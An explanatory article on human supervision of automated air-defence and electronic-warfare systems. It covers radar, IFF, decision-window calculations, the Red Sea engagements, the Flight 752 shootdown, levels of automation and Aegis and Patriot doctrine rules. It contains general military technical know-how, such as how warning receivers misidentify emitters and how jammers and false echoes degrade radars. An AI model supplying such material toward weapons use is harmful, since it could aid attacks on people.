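# Human supervision of automated sensing and electronic warfare systems under time pressure

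## What are these systems, and what does their supervisor do?

Armed forces use networks of radars, radio receivers, computers and weapons to find and stop approaching aircraft and missiles. Some of the weapons destroy the attacker, while others, the jammers and decoys of electronic warfare, interfere with its sensors so that it misses. People once did nearly all of this work by hand. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the US Army, describes gun crews who found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them, with little coordination between units. The long-range bomber changed that from the mid-1950s. Missiles cost too much to fire in large numbers, so commanders had to work out which unit was best placed and have it fire one missile, or at most two. Computers took over the message traffic and then began to recommend which unit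 should engage which target. Part of that decision logic is built into Patriot, a missile system that the US Army fielded in the early 1980s.

The person at the console now mostly oversees a machine that does the task, a role engineers call supervisory control. Air and missile defence has drawn accident inquiries and years of army research, much of it on Patriot. Yet Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) found the concept "largely unaddressed" in that field, especially how to train and evaluate the skills, so they interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. Electronic warfare operators have received much less attention. The public material on their work is largely doctrine and engineering handbooks, which explain how the equipment works but rarely how well people operate it.

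### One contact, from echo to response

Suppose an unknown aircraft is flying towards a warship. The ship's radar sends out a pulse of radio energy, and the aircraft reflects a tiny part of it back. The aircraft's distance, or range, is cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ is the time the pulse takes to travel out and back (O'Donnell, 2002, *Introduction to Radar Systems*). An echo that returns after one thousandth of a second puts the aircraft 150 kilometres away. A narrow beam gives the aircraft's direction, and the strength of the echo gives a rough idea of its size.

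A radar measures speed using the Doppler effect, the change in frequency that motion causes. The shift is 2v/λ, where v is the speed towards the radar and λ is the wavelength. For a radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres, an aircraft closing at 250 metres a second shifts the echo by 5,000 cycles a second. Land and sea hardly shift their echoes, so a radar can separate an aircraft from the much stronger echoes of the ground behind it. But an aircraft flying across the beam has almost no closing speed, so the radar can fail to distinguish its echo from the ground's.

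Even detection involves a kind of judgment, because every receiver contains random noise and the equipment registers a target only when the signal rises above a set threshold. A low threshold lets peaks of noise cause false alarms, while a high one makes the radar miss weak targets, and no setting removes both errors.

The computer then joins successive detections into a track, the running record of one object's position, course, speed and assigned identity. Many radars maintain several tracks while searching for new targets. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012) notes that each track is then less precise than if the radar followed only one target, because the radar divides its computing time among several targets.

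Most operators today work from these tracks and never look at the echoes. In the handbook's comparison of the two kinds of display, an operator looking at the raw one can pick out three real targets and a "ghost", a false return from birds, weather or a stray reflection. On the computer-made display, the first target comes and goes, the third is missing because it was too weak for the computer to recognise, and the ghost appears as a crisp symbol. The ghost might instead be a real aircraft with jamming characteristics that the computer recognised and the operator did not. Still, anyone supervising the computer-made display starts from a picture that is already missing some information and contains some errors.

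The next two steps are classification, which determines what kind of object the track is (such as an airliner, a fighter or a missile), and identification, which determines whose it is. Speed, height and route help with both. Identification also uses IFF (identification friend or foe), in which the ship transmits a coded series of radio pulses, commonly at 1030 megahertz. If the code is right, a transponder on the aircraft replies at 1090 megahertz with a code of its own. The reply leaves the aircraft at about 10 watts, compared with microwatts for a radar echo, so it is far easier to receive. Airliners also reply, in a mode they share with military aircraft for air traffic control. Only a reply in the encrypted military modes, 4 and 5, shows that an aircraft is a friend. The lack of a reply shows much less, because an enemy will not reply, but neither will a friend whose transponder has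 failed or holds the wrong code.

If nothing marks the aircraft as friendly or civilian, the system ranks it against the other tracks, typically by how directly it is heading for the ship and how soon it could arrive. A fire-control computer uses the aircraft's course and speed to predict where a missile would meet it. Once that point is within the missile's range and the weapon has locked on, the officer in charge can fire. The ship might instead use a gun, a jammer or a decoy, or several of these together. The radar then scans again, and the process repeats for anything still flying.

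### Listening, jamming and protecting

A radar must transmit to detect anything, and anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the transmission. Aircraft and ships carry warning receivers for this purpose. In O'Donnell's form of the radar equation, the energy that returns to a radar contains the factor 1/(4πR²) twice, once for the trip out and once for the trip back, where R is the distance. Doubling the distance therefore reduces the echo to a sixteenth, but it reduces the signal at the warning receiver only to a quarter, because that signal makes only the outward trip. As a result, the receiver can often pick up a radar that cannot yet detect the aircraft carrying it.

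The receiver gets a stream of pulses with a frequency, a rhythm and a direction. It gets no echo time, so it cannot measure distance directly. To identify the emitter, it compares the pulses with a threat library, a stored list of known radars. The match can be wrong in ways that nobody at the display would notice. For example, the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division describes a simple receiver that covers 2 to 4 gigahertz and checks only the interval between pulses. It gives the same name to any other transmitter in that band with the same interval.

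A better receiver that measures frequency can still misidentify a radar. Like most radios, it mixes the incoming signal with one of its own and processes the difference between their frequencies. If its own signal is at 6 gigahertz, a threat at 8.5 gigahertz appears at 2.5. A different radar at 9.5 gigahertz can also appear at 2.5, because the receiver's circuits also generate a weak signal at double the original frequency, and 12 minus 9.5 is 2.5. If the filters happen to let only that false product through, the screen shows the wrong radar.

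Listening of this kind belongs to electronic support, one of the three branches of electronic warfare. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), support identifies and catalogues emissions, attack uses electromagnetic energy to degrade or deny an enemy's use of the spectrum, and protection preserves one's own access to it. The US joint doctrine publication *JP 3-85* (2020), which has replaced "electronic" with "electromagnetic" in all three names, separates support from signals intelligence by purpose and by who gives the orders, since the same intercept can be used to warn a pilot now and for an analyst's work later. Electronic attack includes jamming, missiles that home on radars, and chaff, a cloud of reflecting material that transmits nothing.

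People most often confuse electronic attack with electronic protection, because both can help a ship survive. Jamming the radar in an incoming missile is electronic attack, even when the purpose is defensive, because it denies the enemy the use of the spectrum to guide a weapon. Varying the interval between the ship's own radar pulses to reduce the effect of enemy jamming is electronic protection. A person or an automated system has to decide to start jamming, while much of electronic protection is built into the equipment and works without any decision in the moment.

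### What supervisory control means

The term comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who was thinking about spaceflight. Radio signals take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so controllers on the ground cannot steer it in real time. Sheridan proposed leaving some of the control intelligence with the people on the ground and putting the rest on board. Air defence uses the same solution because the person, rather than the signal, is too slow.

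Hawley and colleagues adopt Sheridan's definition of supervisory control, in which one or more operators continually program a computer and receive information from it, while the computer acts on the world through its own sensors and effectors. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, write that the operator interacts "intermittently". The two descriptions are consistent if "continually" means "repeatedly". Between interactions, the machine works alone, and the supervisor has to keep up with what it is doing.

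Sheridan lists five tasks that remain with the person. The first is planning. Before the watch, a ship's crew decides what to defend and what behaviour should count as a threat. The crew then "teaches" the machine, in Sheridan's term, by choosing its mode, entering limits or loading a threat library. During the watch, operators monitor the displays and intervene when something looks wrong, for example by correcting a track's identity or taking direct control. Afterwards, they learn from what happened.

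These tasks form nested loops. Monitoring mostly leads to more monitoring, an intervention usually ends with a new instruction, and what the supervisor learns informs the next plan. A good deal of human control over an engagement therefore happens hours before it, when someone chooses the settings. An operator who has no time to respond to a particular missile may still have shaped the response by choosing the settings earlier, or may be using settings that someone else chose.

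Researchers disagree slightly about what effective supervision requires. John Hawley and Anna Mares, writing about Patriot in 2007, called supervisory control effective when soldiers, not the system, make the final firing decisions. Drzymala and colleagues agree that firing decisions matter, but say the operator must also understand how the mission, the settings and the crew's roles fit together, read the system's cues correctly, and adapt when conditions change. The broader definition is more useful because a person can control firing without knowing whether the track on the screen should be fired on.

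Operators still do some manual work. Hawley and colleagues describe a continuum between supervision and manual control, on which operators mostly supervise but sometimes handle a single target themselves.

### Who sits where

A warship's combat information centre, now called the combat direction centre on US aircraft carriers, is a closed, dim room full of consoles. The people at the radars are often enlisted Operations Specialists. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026) lists their duties as running the surveillance radars and identification equipment, interpreting the picture and making recommendations to senior leadership. According to an older US Navy text, *Division Officer Training*, they work under a detection and tracking supervisor, who oversees the air tracker, the surface tracker and the identification operator, is responsible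 for the accuracy of the contact data, and reports to the ship's weapons coordinator.

The central supervisor is the tactical action officer, whose main job aboard the carrier John C. Stennis is the ship's self-defence, according to *This is the TAO…* (Okerman, 2019). Large screens show the tracks, and voice circuits connect the people in the room. *Division Officer Training* lists one circuit for air contacts from the search radar, another that joins all the tracking consoles, and a separate one for electronic warfare information. The tactical action officer therefore supervises people as well as machines, and may hear about a radar contact and a warning-receiver contact from two different people before anyone has established that both are the same aircraft.

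In a Patriot battery, a crew of three does the work in one van, the engagement control station. The tactical control officer and the tactical control assistant operate the automated system, and the network switch operator handles communications. With such a small crew, one person may have to manage the system's settings and control its fire at the same time, which Patriot soldiers call "double-hatting". A battalion-level post coordinates several of these vans and has a limited ability to affect them remotely.

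The crew size of electronic warfare aircraft varies by type. The US Navy's EA-18G Growler, a jamming aircraft built on a fighter's airframe, carries a pilot in front and an electronic warfare officer behind. Its predecessor, the EA-6B Prowler, had a pilot and three officers for the electronic work. In a single-seat fighter, the pilot supervises the warning receiver, jammer and decoys while flying the aeroplane, without the team that an officer in a ship's operations room can consult.

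### Consent and exception

The supervisor's control depends heavily on what the system does without their input. Under management by consent, the system proposes an action and waits for approval. Under management by exception, it acts unless the supervisor vetoes the action in time. Cummings and colleagues match these arrangements to Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes, respectively. There are other levels of automation, but most of the argument about human control concerns the difference between these two.

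Suppose the aircraft from the earlier example approaches a Patriot crew operating in semi-automatic mode. The system has classified the track as hostile and recommends a launch, but it won't fire without the tactical control officer's approval. The officer sees no IFF reply, calls battalion to ask whether a friendly aircraft is due on that route, and waits. If battalion confirms that the aircraft is friendly, the officer withholds approval. If the line is dead and the officer keeps waiting, there is still no launch, and an enemy aircraft can attack.

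In automatic mode, the system chooses the same target from the same track, but it fires when time runs out unless the officer vetoes the launch. The officer makes the same call. If the answer comes early enough, the officer can veto. If it comes a second too late, the missile has already launched, and a friendly crew may die while their identity is still being discussed. The officer has behaved identically in both cases. Hesitation under consent lets an attacker through, whereas under exception it lets the system shoot down the target, whether hostile or friendly.

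A self-protection jammer may also wait for the crew to turn it on, or it may start as soon as the warning receiver detects a missile radar and leave the crew to switch it off. Automatic jamming is easier to justify than automatic missile launch because a needless burst of jamming kills nobody, though it can reveal the aircraft's position and disrupt friendly radios.

A crew can move between the arrangements as the threat changes. Sheridan calls handing a task over and taking it back "trading" control, and Hawley and colleagues apply the term to a Patriot operator who switches to automatic mode for a ballistic missile. Crews used that mode successfully against such missiles in both Gulf wars. In the same report, Hawley and colleagues attribute Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft to misclassified tracks, an error that occurs several steps before the point where an officer can use a veto.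 To use the veto well, the officer must notice the error during the countdown, even though the display presents the classification as settled fact.

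## How much time does the operator have?

How long that countdown lasts depends first on how far away the ship can detect the attacker. The time that matters to the operator is the decision window, which runs from when they have usable information to the last moment a decision can still take effect. A few lines of arithmetic give a rough estimate for a missile flying just above the sea.

### A missile coming over the horizon

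Radar waves travel almost straight while the earth curves away beneath them, so a ship cannot detect a low missile until it comes over the horizon. From a height h, the distance to the horizon is about √(2Rh), where R is the earth's radius. The air bends radar waves slightly downwards and lets them reach a little further, which engineers allow for by using a radius one third larger than the real one. With h in metres, the distance comes to 4.12√h kilometres. The missile is also above the water and has a horizon of its own, so the two distances add up:

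horizon distance in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

For a ship's antenna 20 metres above the sea, a missile flying at 5 metres would come over the horizon at a distance of 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 27.6 kilometres. An airliner at 10,000 metres would come over the same horizon at about 430 kilometres.

The crew cannot spend all of those 27.6 kilometres thinking. Suppose that the ship has to destroy the missile 5 kilometres away, that its interceptor flies at 900 metres a second, and that detection and launch preparation together take 10 seconds. These are illustrative round numbers and describe no particular ship. The interceptor needs 5.6 seconds to fly 5 kilometres, so it has to leave that long before the two meet. The decision window W is then

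W = (D − d)/v − d/u − p

where D is the horizon distance, d the distance of the interception, v the missile's speed, u the interceptor's speed and p the time for detection and preparation.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's flight from 27.6 km to 5 km | 75.5 s | 25.2 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Less detection and preparation | 10 s | 10 s |
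| Left for the decision | about 60 s | about 10 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts its approach time to a third, but the window shrinks about sixfold because the other 15.6 seconds stay the same. Those seconds take up a fifth of the slow missile's approach and well over half of the fast one's. At about 1,450 metres a second, a little over four times the speed of sound, they take up all of it. The ship can intercept a missile that fast at 5 kilometres only if someone made the decision before it appeared.

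The formula can also be used to compare ways of gaining time. Raising the antenna to 30 metres adds about 4 kilometres of warning, which gives the crew 14 more seconds against the slow missile but less than 5 against the fast one. Halving the preparation time adds 5 seconds in both cases. That hardly matters when the crew has a minute, but it lengthens a ten-second window by half.

A common argument for taking people out of the process is that they limit its speed. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, for example, argues that AI can shrink the time needed to observe and interpret a situation to almost nothing, but that the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. This reasoning fits a race in which the faster side keeps gaining. A ship under attack faces a deadline instead, so each second the machine saves on detection or preparation gives the person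 another second to decide. The argument is much stronger when no time is left for a person to decide.

The real window could be longer or shorter than the table shows. An aircraft overhead can detect the missile before it crosses the ship's horizon, but the ship's own radar may need several detections amid echoes from the waves before it has a track reliable enough to display. The calculation also assumes a single missile, and a crew facing several must divide the same time among them. Even with one missile, there is little time to recover from a miss. If the interceptor fails at 5 kilometres, the slow missile reaches the ship 17 seconds later and the fast one in under 6.

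### Machine time and human time

Electronic warfare happens on much shorter timescales. A radar pulse typically lasts a few microseconds (millionths of a second), and the echo from a missile 27.6 kilometres away reaches the radar 184 microseconds after the pulse is sent. A radar can switch from searching to tracking in far less than a second, so a jammer that responds too late will be jamming a mode the radar is no longer using. Some jammers send back a false echo to make the target seem further away than it is, and a timing error of one microsecond moves that false target by 150 metres.

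People need about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal they are expecting, such as a light that means "press the button". In that time, a radar that transmits a thousand pulses a second sends about 250. Checking an ambiguous track takes tens of seconds, because the operator has to read its height and speed, look for an IFF reply and perhaps ask someone else over a voice circuit. Both times are rough, and the second depends heavily on whom the operator asks, but better estimates would not change the conclusion that checking a track takes far longer than reacting to a simple signal.

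A person therefore cannot approve a jammer's response to each pulse or mode change, but can decide beforehand which emitters it may jam, which techniques it may use, and when it must not transmit.

Launching an interceptor is different, at least against the slower missile. A minute is enough for an officer to make a real check, and possibly call another unit, before approving that one launch. Ten seconds is enough to say yes or no to a track that is already clear, but probably too short to resolve a doubtful one. In that case, most of the crew's judgment has to go into limits set earlier: which combination of speed, height and direction counts as an attack, in which sector the system may fire, and how long the permission lasts.

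The same piece in The Cipher Brief argues that much of the machine's benefit is lost if a human reviewer redoes its work, but that there is little point in having a reviewer who doesn't. Ten seconds is too short to redo the work, but a reviewer can still help by checking one piece of information the machine doesn't have, such as whether a friendly aircraft is due to land. That takes a second or two if the reviewer already knows the answer, and far too long if the reviewer has to ask.

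### Reaction times in the Red Sea

Since October 2023, crews of US warships in the Red Sea have had to make such decisions repeatedly, against missiles and drones fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. The destroyer Carney had engaged Houthi weapons 51 times by the time it came home in May 2024, according to officials cited by Task & Purpose. Its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, said his crew had to determine whether a missile was inbound, whether it was where the ship could hit it, and whether anyone was out on deck, where a launch could injure them. He said the whole process took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds".

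Robertson's figure seems to include detection as well as the decision, so it should be compared with the sum of the table's last two rows, rather than with the ten-second window alone. That sum is about 70 seconds for the slow missile and 20 for the fast one, so a crew as quick as his would have just enough time to deal with the fast missile. The geometry is also different, because Military Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (2024) links the figure to anti-ship ballistic missiles, which come down from a great height and are not hidden by the horizon. His account supports only the human part of the estimate, that a practised crew can get through a short list of checks in 10 or 20 seconds. It is weak evidence even for that, since it is a captain's recollection for reporters and not a timing from the ship's recorders.

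The crew had also had time to practise and to expect attacks. Surprise makes the start of the window harder to use. *USS Carney* (Rooney, 2024) describes 19 October 2023, the day the ship fired on a mixed Houthi attack, as routine until about four in the afternoon.

In January 2024, a low-flying cruise missile got within a mile of the destroyer Gravely before the ship shot it down with its close-in weapon, a last-ditch defence for very short range. SOFX's *US Navy Destroyer Deploys CIWS to Neutralize Incoming Houthi Missile*, relaying a CNN report based on four US officials, adds that destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. At 300 metres a second, a missile one mile away would reach the ship in about five seconds.

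If the crew in the worked example wants to intercept the slow missile at eight miles, or about 13 kilometres, the window for deciding falls from 60 seconds to about 25, because the interceptor has further to fly and must leave sooner. Against the fast missile there is no window at that distance. Firing early keeps a second chance to intercept, but it leaves the crew less time to make sure of the target.

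These reaction times don't show whether the crews identified their targets correctly. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg fired on two US Navy jets and destroyed one, which its crew had mistaken for a cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

### Flight 752

A mistaken decision on land is documented in much more detail. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that hosted US troops, and its air defences were expecting a counterattack. The crew operated a Tor-M1 (also called the SA-15), a vehicle that carries short-range missiles and the radars to guide them.

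Iran's official account is the final accident report by its Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, *بررسی سانحه پرواز PS752* (2021). The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) quotes its timeline and tests it against video, expert advice and classified intelligence. Neither government is neutral. Iran's investigators excluded the military's conduct from their investigation, while Canada had lost 55 citizens and had no access to the launcher's recorders. But the Canadian team found nothing to contradict the Iranian times, and security-camera footage confirms that the two missiles were launched about 30 seconds apart.

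According to that timeline, the operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre at 06:14:19 local time. He received no answer and fired 20 seconds later, at 06:14:39. The missile exploded after 17 seconds, and he fired another at 06:15:09. Three days after the disaster, Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had "10 seconds" to decide. The Canadian chronology also puts the operator's classification of the aircraft as a threat at 06:13:56, which would be 43 seconds before the first launch. That entry rests on an earlier Iranian report, from July 2020, so the 43-second interval combines two accounts and deserves little weight.

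All of these figures describe the time he took or the time a general said he had. The time available depends on what he believed was coming. A cruise missile at 300 metres a second would cross the launcher's range of 12 to 16 kilometres in 40 to 53 seconds, and the interceptor's flight would use up part of that. A window of 10 or 20 seconds is therefore plausible for the threat he thought he saw, though there was no real deadline because the aircraft was an airliner.

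His display was wrong before those seconds began. A crew has to align the launcher's direction system with north so that bearings on the screen match actual bearings. Iran's final report attributes a misalignment of 105 degrees to human error. The July 2020 report had put it at 107 degrees, as Binnie (2020) noted for the defence publisher Janes. An airliner climbing away from the airport to the south-east would have seemed to approach from the south-west, the direction of Iraq, from which the crew may well have expected an attack.

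The operator should still have had other clues to what the aircraft was. Missile experts told the Canadian team that the misalignment would not have changed the aircraft's apparent speed or climb, and a climbing aircraft does not behave like an incoming cruise missile. But the team did not know how precisely this launcher displayed height, and screens of this kind typically show an unidentified object only as an icon. IFF may not have helped either. Russian IFF sets are known to transmit in a different frequency band from airliners' transponders, so a working transponder could have failed to reply. The team could not find out whether this launcher had such a set or whether it was switched on.

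The remaining check was the link to command. Iran's procedure required the operator to have the coordination centre verify the target and approve the launch, which is management by consent over a communications network. The centre's recordings contain no trace of a message from him, and the Canadian team could not confirm that he sent one. Hajizadeh suggested that the network was clogged or jammed. The team found no evidence of jamming and thought it more likely that the channel or the people at the command post were overloaded. Without a reply, the procedure required him to hold fire. He fired anyway, as Iran repeated before the International Court of Justice in its *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025), which calls the launch unauthorised and contrary to mandatory regulations. An operator who believed the missile was real had reason to fear waiting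 because, as the Government of Canada notes, attackers usually target launchers like this one first.

The operator could probably still have stopped the attack after firing, because the launcher steers its missile by radio. The experts thought he could have prevented a hit by cutting off the guidance at any point before interception. With this kind of weapon, an operator can stop an attack after it is too late to order one, in this case for another 17 seconds. But the extra time helps only if new information arrives, and none was coming from the coordination centre.

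There had been more time to find the fault earlier in the morning. Iran says that the misalignment arose when the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 04:54, and that the launcher then stood by until 06:07, five minutes before the airliner took off. The Canadian team doubted this because such a short move does not normally require realignment, and a crew on the highest alert would be unlikely to leave its radar off. Four other airliners departed between the move and Flight 752's departure. If the radar was on, each of them would also have appeared in the wrong place, and comparing one of their bearings with air traffic control's would have exposed the fault. The launcher had been operating for between seven and eight minutes before it fired by Iran's account, and probably for about six hours by Canada's.

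## How is the work divided between operator and machine?

The operator who fired on Flight 752 identified the track and launched the missiles himself. Many air-defence systems can identify a track, select it as a target and fire at it automatically. Since the 1950s, engineers and psychologists have proposed several ways of deciding which of these jobs to automate, and most began as criticisms of an earlier proposal.

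### From a list to a scale

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who were working on air traffic control, listed people as better at recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgment, and machines as better at responding quickly, doing repetitive work and calculating. The resulting advice was to give each task to whichever does it better. Hawley and colleagues think this worked reasonably well while machines were simple. A person read the radar screen, a machine calculated where to aim, and there was little reason to swap them. Once computers can recognise some patterns too, the list needs rewriting every time they improve.

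In 1963, Jordan objected to comparing people with machines. He thought the two complement each other, so designers should ask how they would do a task together. When they identify an aircraft, for example, the computer can supply its height and speed while the officer supplies the flight schedule.

Chapanis took the opposite view in 1970 and advised designers to automate whatever a machine can do, partly because improving a machine's reliability usually costs less than improving a person's. The operator is left with the remaining tasks, which may be the wrong amount of work or may not fit together into a job that anyone can understand. If software identifies every routine track and passes on only the doubtful ones, the operator has nothing to do for most of the watch and then has to judge a doubtful track without having followed the ordinary traffic around it.

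In real projects, managers settle much of the division before anyone compares the abilities of operator and machine. In Bailey's 1983 account, cited by Hawley and colleagues, managers assign some jobs to the machine in advance, performance requirements determine the assignment of others, and only the rest are open to analysis. Policy can also settle the division, as when a government requires human approval for every launch, perhaps because it wants a person to be responsible however accurate the computer is.

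None of this describes the cases in between, where a person and a computer both take part in one decision. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank supplied a scale for those in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan's 1992 version has ten levels:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
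4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports if its own program calls for a report.
10. It acts alone and ignores the person.

Management by consent is level 5 and management by exception is level 6. The steps between levels are unequal. Moving from level 4 to level 5 saves the operator some button-pressing, whereas moving from 5 to 6 means the machine acts if nobody responds. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards. If the veto period at level 6 is shorter than the operator's reaction time, the system works like one at level 7.

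### Four stages instead of one scale

A single rating of a system's automation does not show which parts of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore proposed in 2000 that designers set a separate level of automation for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A radar might find and track aircraft automatically while a person identifies them, or software might do all of this and leave only the launch to a person.

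Engineers often divide these systems differently. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (2020), an article in a Johns Hopkins engineering journal, divides US Navy combat systems into detect, control and engage components. The control components both identify targets and decide whether to engage them. That division makes sense for building the equipment, but it groups identification with the decision to fire, and a supervisor needs to know whether the operator or the machine did each. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, proposes something closer to the four stages. It calls for anyone who describes a system as autonomous to state which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in practice.

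The table applies the four stages to some real systems. Its Aegis and Patriot rows follow a comparison in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a paper by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Aegis is the US Navy's main air-defence combat system, and Phalanx is the close-in gun that many warships carry. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx among weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Counter-drone systems vary widely, so the last row describes one common arrangement rather than a particular product.

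| System and setting | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, alerting the crew | Radar tracks; IFF queries automatic or manual | Identification automatic or manual | Computer picks out threats; crew decides | Crew orders the launch |
| Aegis, firing automatically | Same | Same | Computer applies preset limits; crew can halt it | Automatic |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Radar tracks | Identification automatic or manual | Computer ranks threats; operator decides | Operator orders the launch |
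| Patriot, automatic | Same | Same | Computer applies preset limits; operator can halt it | Automatic |
| Phalanx-type gun, automatic | The gun's own radar searches and tracks | Computer judges the threat from its motion | Computer decides; crew controls when the mode is on | Automatic |
| Counter-drone jammer | Radar, radio receivers and cameras | Software suggests a drone; operator checks the camera | Operator decides | Jammer transmits on the operator's order |

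For both Aegis and Patriot, the two settings differ only in the last two columns. An outsider can therefore learn from the label "semi-automatic" who orders the launch, but not who decided that the target was hostile. The comparison relies on old public documents, including a Patriot field manual from 1987, a navy training manual from 1991 and a student thesis on Aegis from 2003. Current software may well have settings that are not in the table.

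Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also set out what should limit the level of automation at each stage. As Hawley and colleagues summarise it, a designer should weigh how reliable the automation is, what happens when it fails, and its likely effects on the operator's workload, awareness, trust and skill. They were willing to give up some theoretical performance to keep a person actively involved. In air defence these considerations conflict at the second stage. A wrong identity carries through to every later step, which is a reason to leave identification to a person. But people are slowest at this step, so there is also reason to automate it when the decision window is short.

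### Rules written before the watch

People can set general rules in advance for the machine to apply later. On an Aegis ship these rules are called doctrine statements, and each one tells the system to act automatically when a track meets stated conditions. Kahn and colleagues describe five kinds. IFF doctrine sends identification queries to anything inside a chosen area. Identification doctrine assigns an identity based on a track's location, speed, course and IFF reply. Drop-Track doctrine removes tracks that look like weather or other clutter. Auto SM, named after the ship's Standard Missile, alerts the crew to threatening targets but leaves the crew to engage them. Auto-Special engages without waiting for the crew, although they can halt it.

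The crew can switch on each of the three identification statements separately, so a ship could query every aircraft automatically and still assign each identity by hand. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for the contents of ships' combat-system manuals, describes the same practice. Its "doctrine management function" lets people insert doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions.

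Here are two invented rules for the ship in the earlier calculation. If a track is closing on the ship, is below 100 metres, is flying faster than 250 metres a second and gives no valid IFF reply, identify it as hostile. If a hostile track comes within 25 kilometres, engage it.

The missile flying at 300 metres a second comes over the horizon at 27.6 kilometres and meets every condition. Less than 9 seconds later it reaches the 25-kilometre line, and the crew can no longer prevent the launch. If the officer who wrote the rule, perhaps hours earlier, had set the line at 10 kilometres, the crew would have had almost a minute to veto the launch. But the interceptor, flying at 900 metres a second, would then have met the missile about 7.5 kilometres from the ship instead of nearly 19, with much less room for a second attempt. These figures leave out the seconds needed for detection and launch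 preparation.

The speed limit involves a similar choice. An attack drone flying at 50 metres a second would be too slow to trigger this rule. Lowering the limit to catch it would also catch helicopters and aircraft coming in to land. A friendly jet with a dead transponder, flying low and fast towards the ship, already meets all the conditions. The officer could exempt the sector that returning aircraft use, but that sector would then depend on slower manual checks. An operator would make the same judgments about a single track, but the officer has time to look at a chart, ask the air wing about its schedule and test the rule against yesterday's traffic. The officer cannot take account of anything that happens after the rule is switched on unless somebody changes the rule.

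In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work describes the shift from semi-autonomous to autonomous weapons as a change in the order of events. A person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own target after a person activates it. Aegis and Patriot can select their own targets in this way under supervision.

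Two of his other examples show how much the surroundings affect whether an early decision stays sound. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. It did not respond to surface ships, no civilians travelled at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were, so a decision made when the mine was laid could stay sound for a long time. LOCAAS was a small flying weapon that searched an area for missile launchers matching a stored library. The Pentagon tested it successfully but never fielded it because leaders worried about unintended attacks, especially during wider or longer searches. The airspace around a warship near a shipping lane and an airport is much more like the LOCAAS case, which is a reason to limit doctrine statements to a small area and a short time.

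### The army's attempt to put the rules in view

Patriot has always run on rules, but its designers wrote most of them into the software, where crews could not see them. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, Hawley (1994) proposed making these rules visible to crews. He built on earlier work by Hamill and Gersh, in which operators wrote their own IF–THEN rules and revised them as events unfolded. Hawley doubted that writing rules during an attack was the best approach. He wanted a complete set prepared beforehand, which the crew would divide between themselves and the computer.

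A Patriot crew working this way would first choose which rules to hand over to the computer, anywhere between the semi-automatic and automatic modes, and set the rules' limits to suit the expected attack. They could also treat groups of tracks differently, for example by identifying every track from the direction of a friendly airfield themselves and letting the computer identify the rest. The computer could then automatically engage any track identified as hostile. During the battle, the crew would watch how well the defence was doing and adjust the limits or take tasks back. Between battles, planners would look for repeated failures and write new rules, without waiting for a new version of the software.

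The hardest rules to write are those about when other rules apply, which Hawley calls meta rules. A simple one, such as "Suspend the speed rule while our own jets are landing", is manageable, but deciding what to do about an airliner that has strayed into a battle may need knowledge that nobody thought to include. Hawley borrows a distinction from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen between behaviour that follows a stored rule and behaviour that needs fresh reasoning because no rule fits. Either the person or the computer can follow stored rules, while fresh reasoning mostly stays with the person, though Hawley expected better software to change this division.

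He planned to test his proposal on a simulator called APAWS. Its builders finished a first prototype in January 1993, but the contract ended for lack of money before they completed the version with the rules. The proposal therefore has no results of its own, and whether crews would divide the rules sensibly is still unknown.

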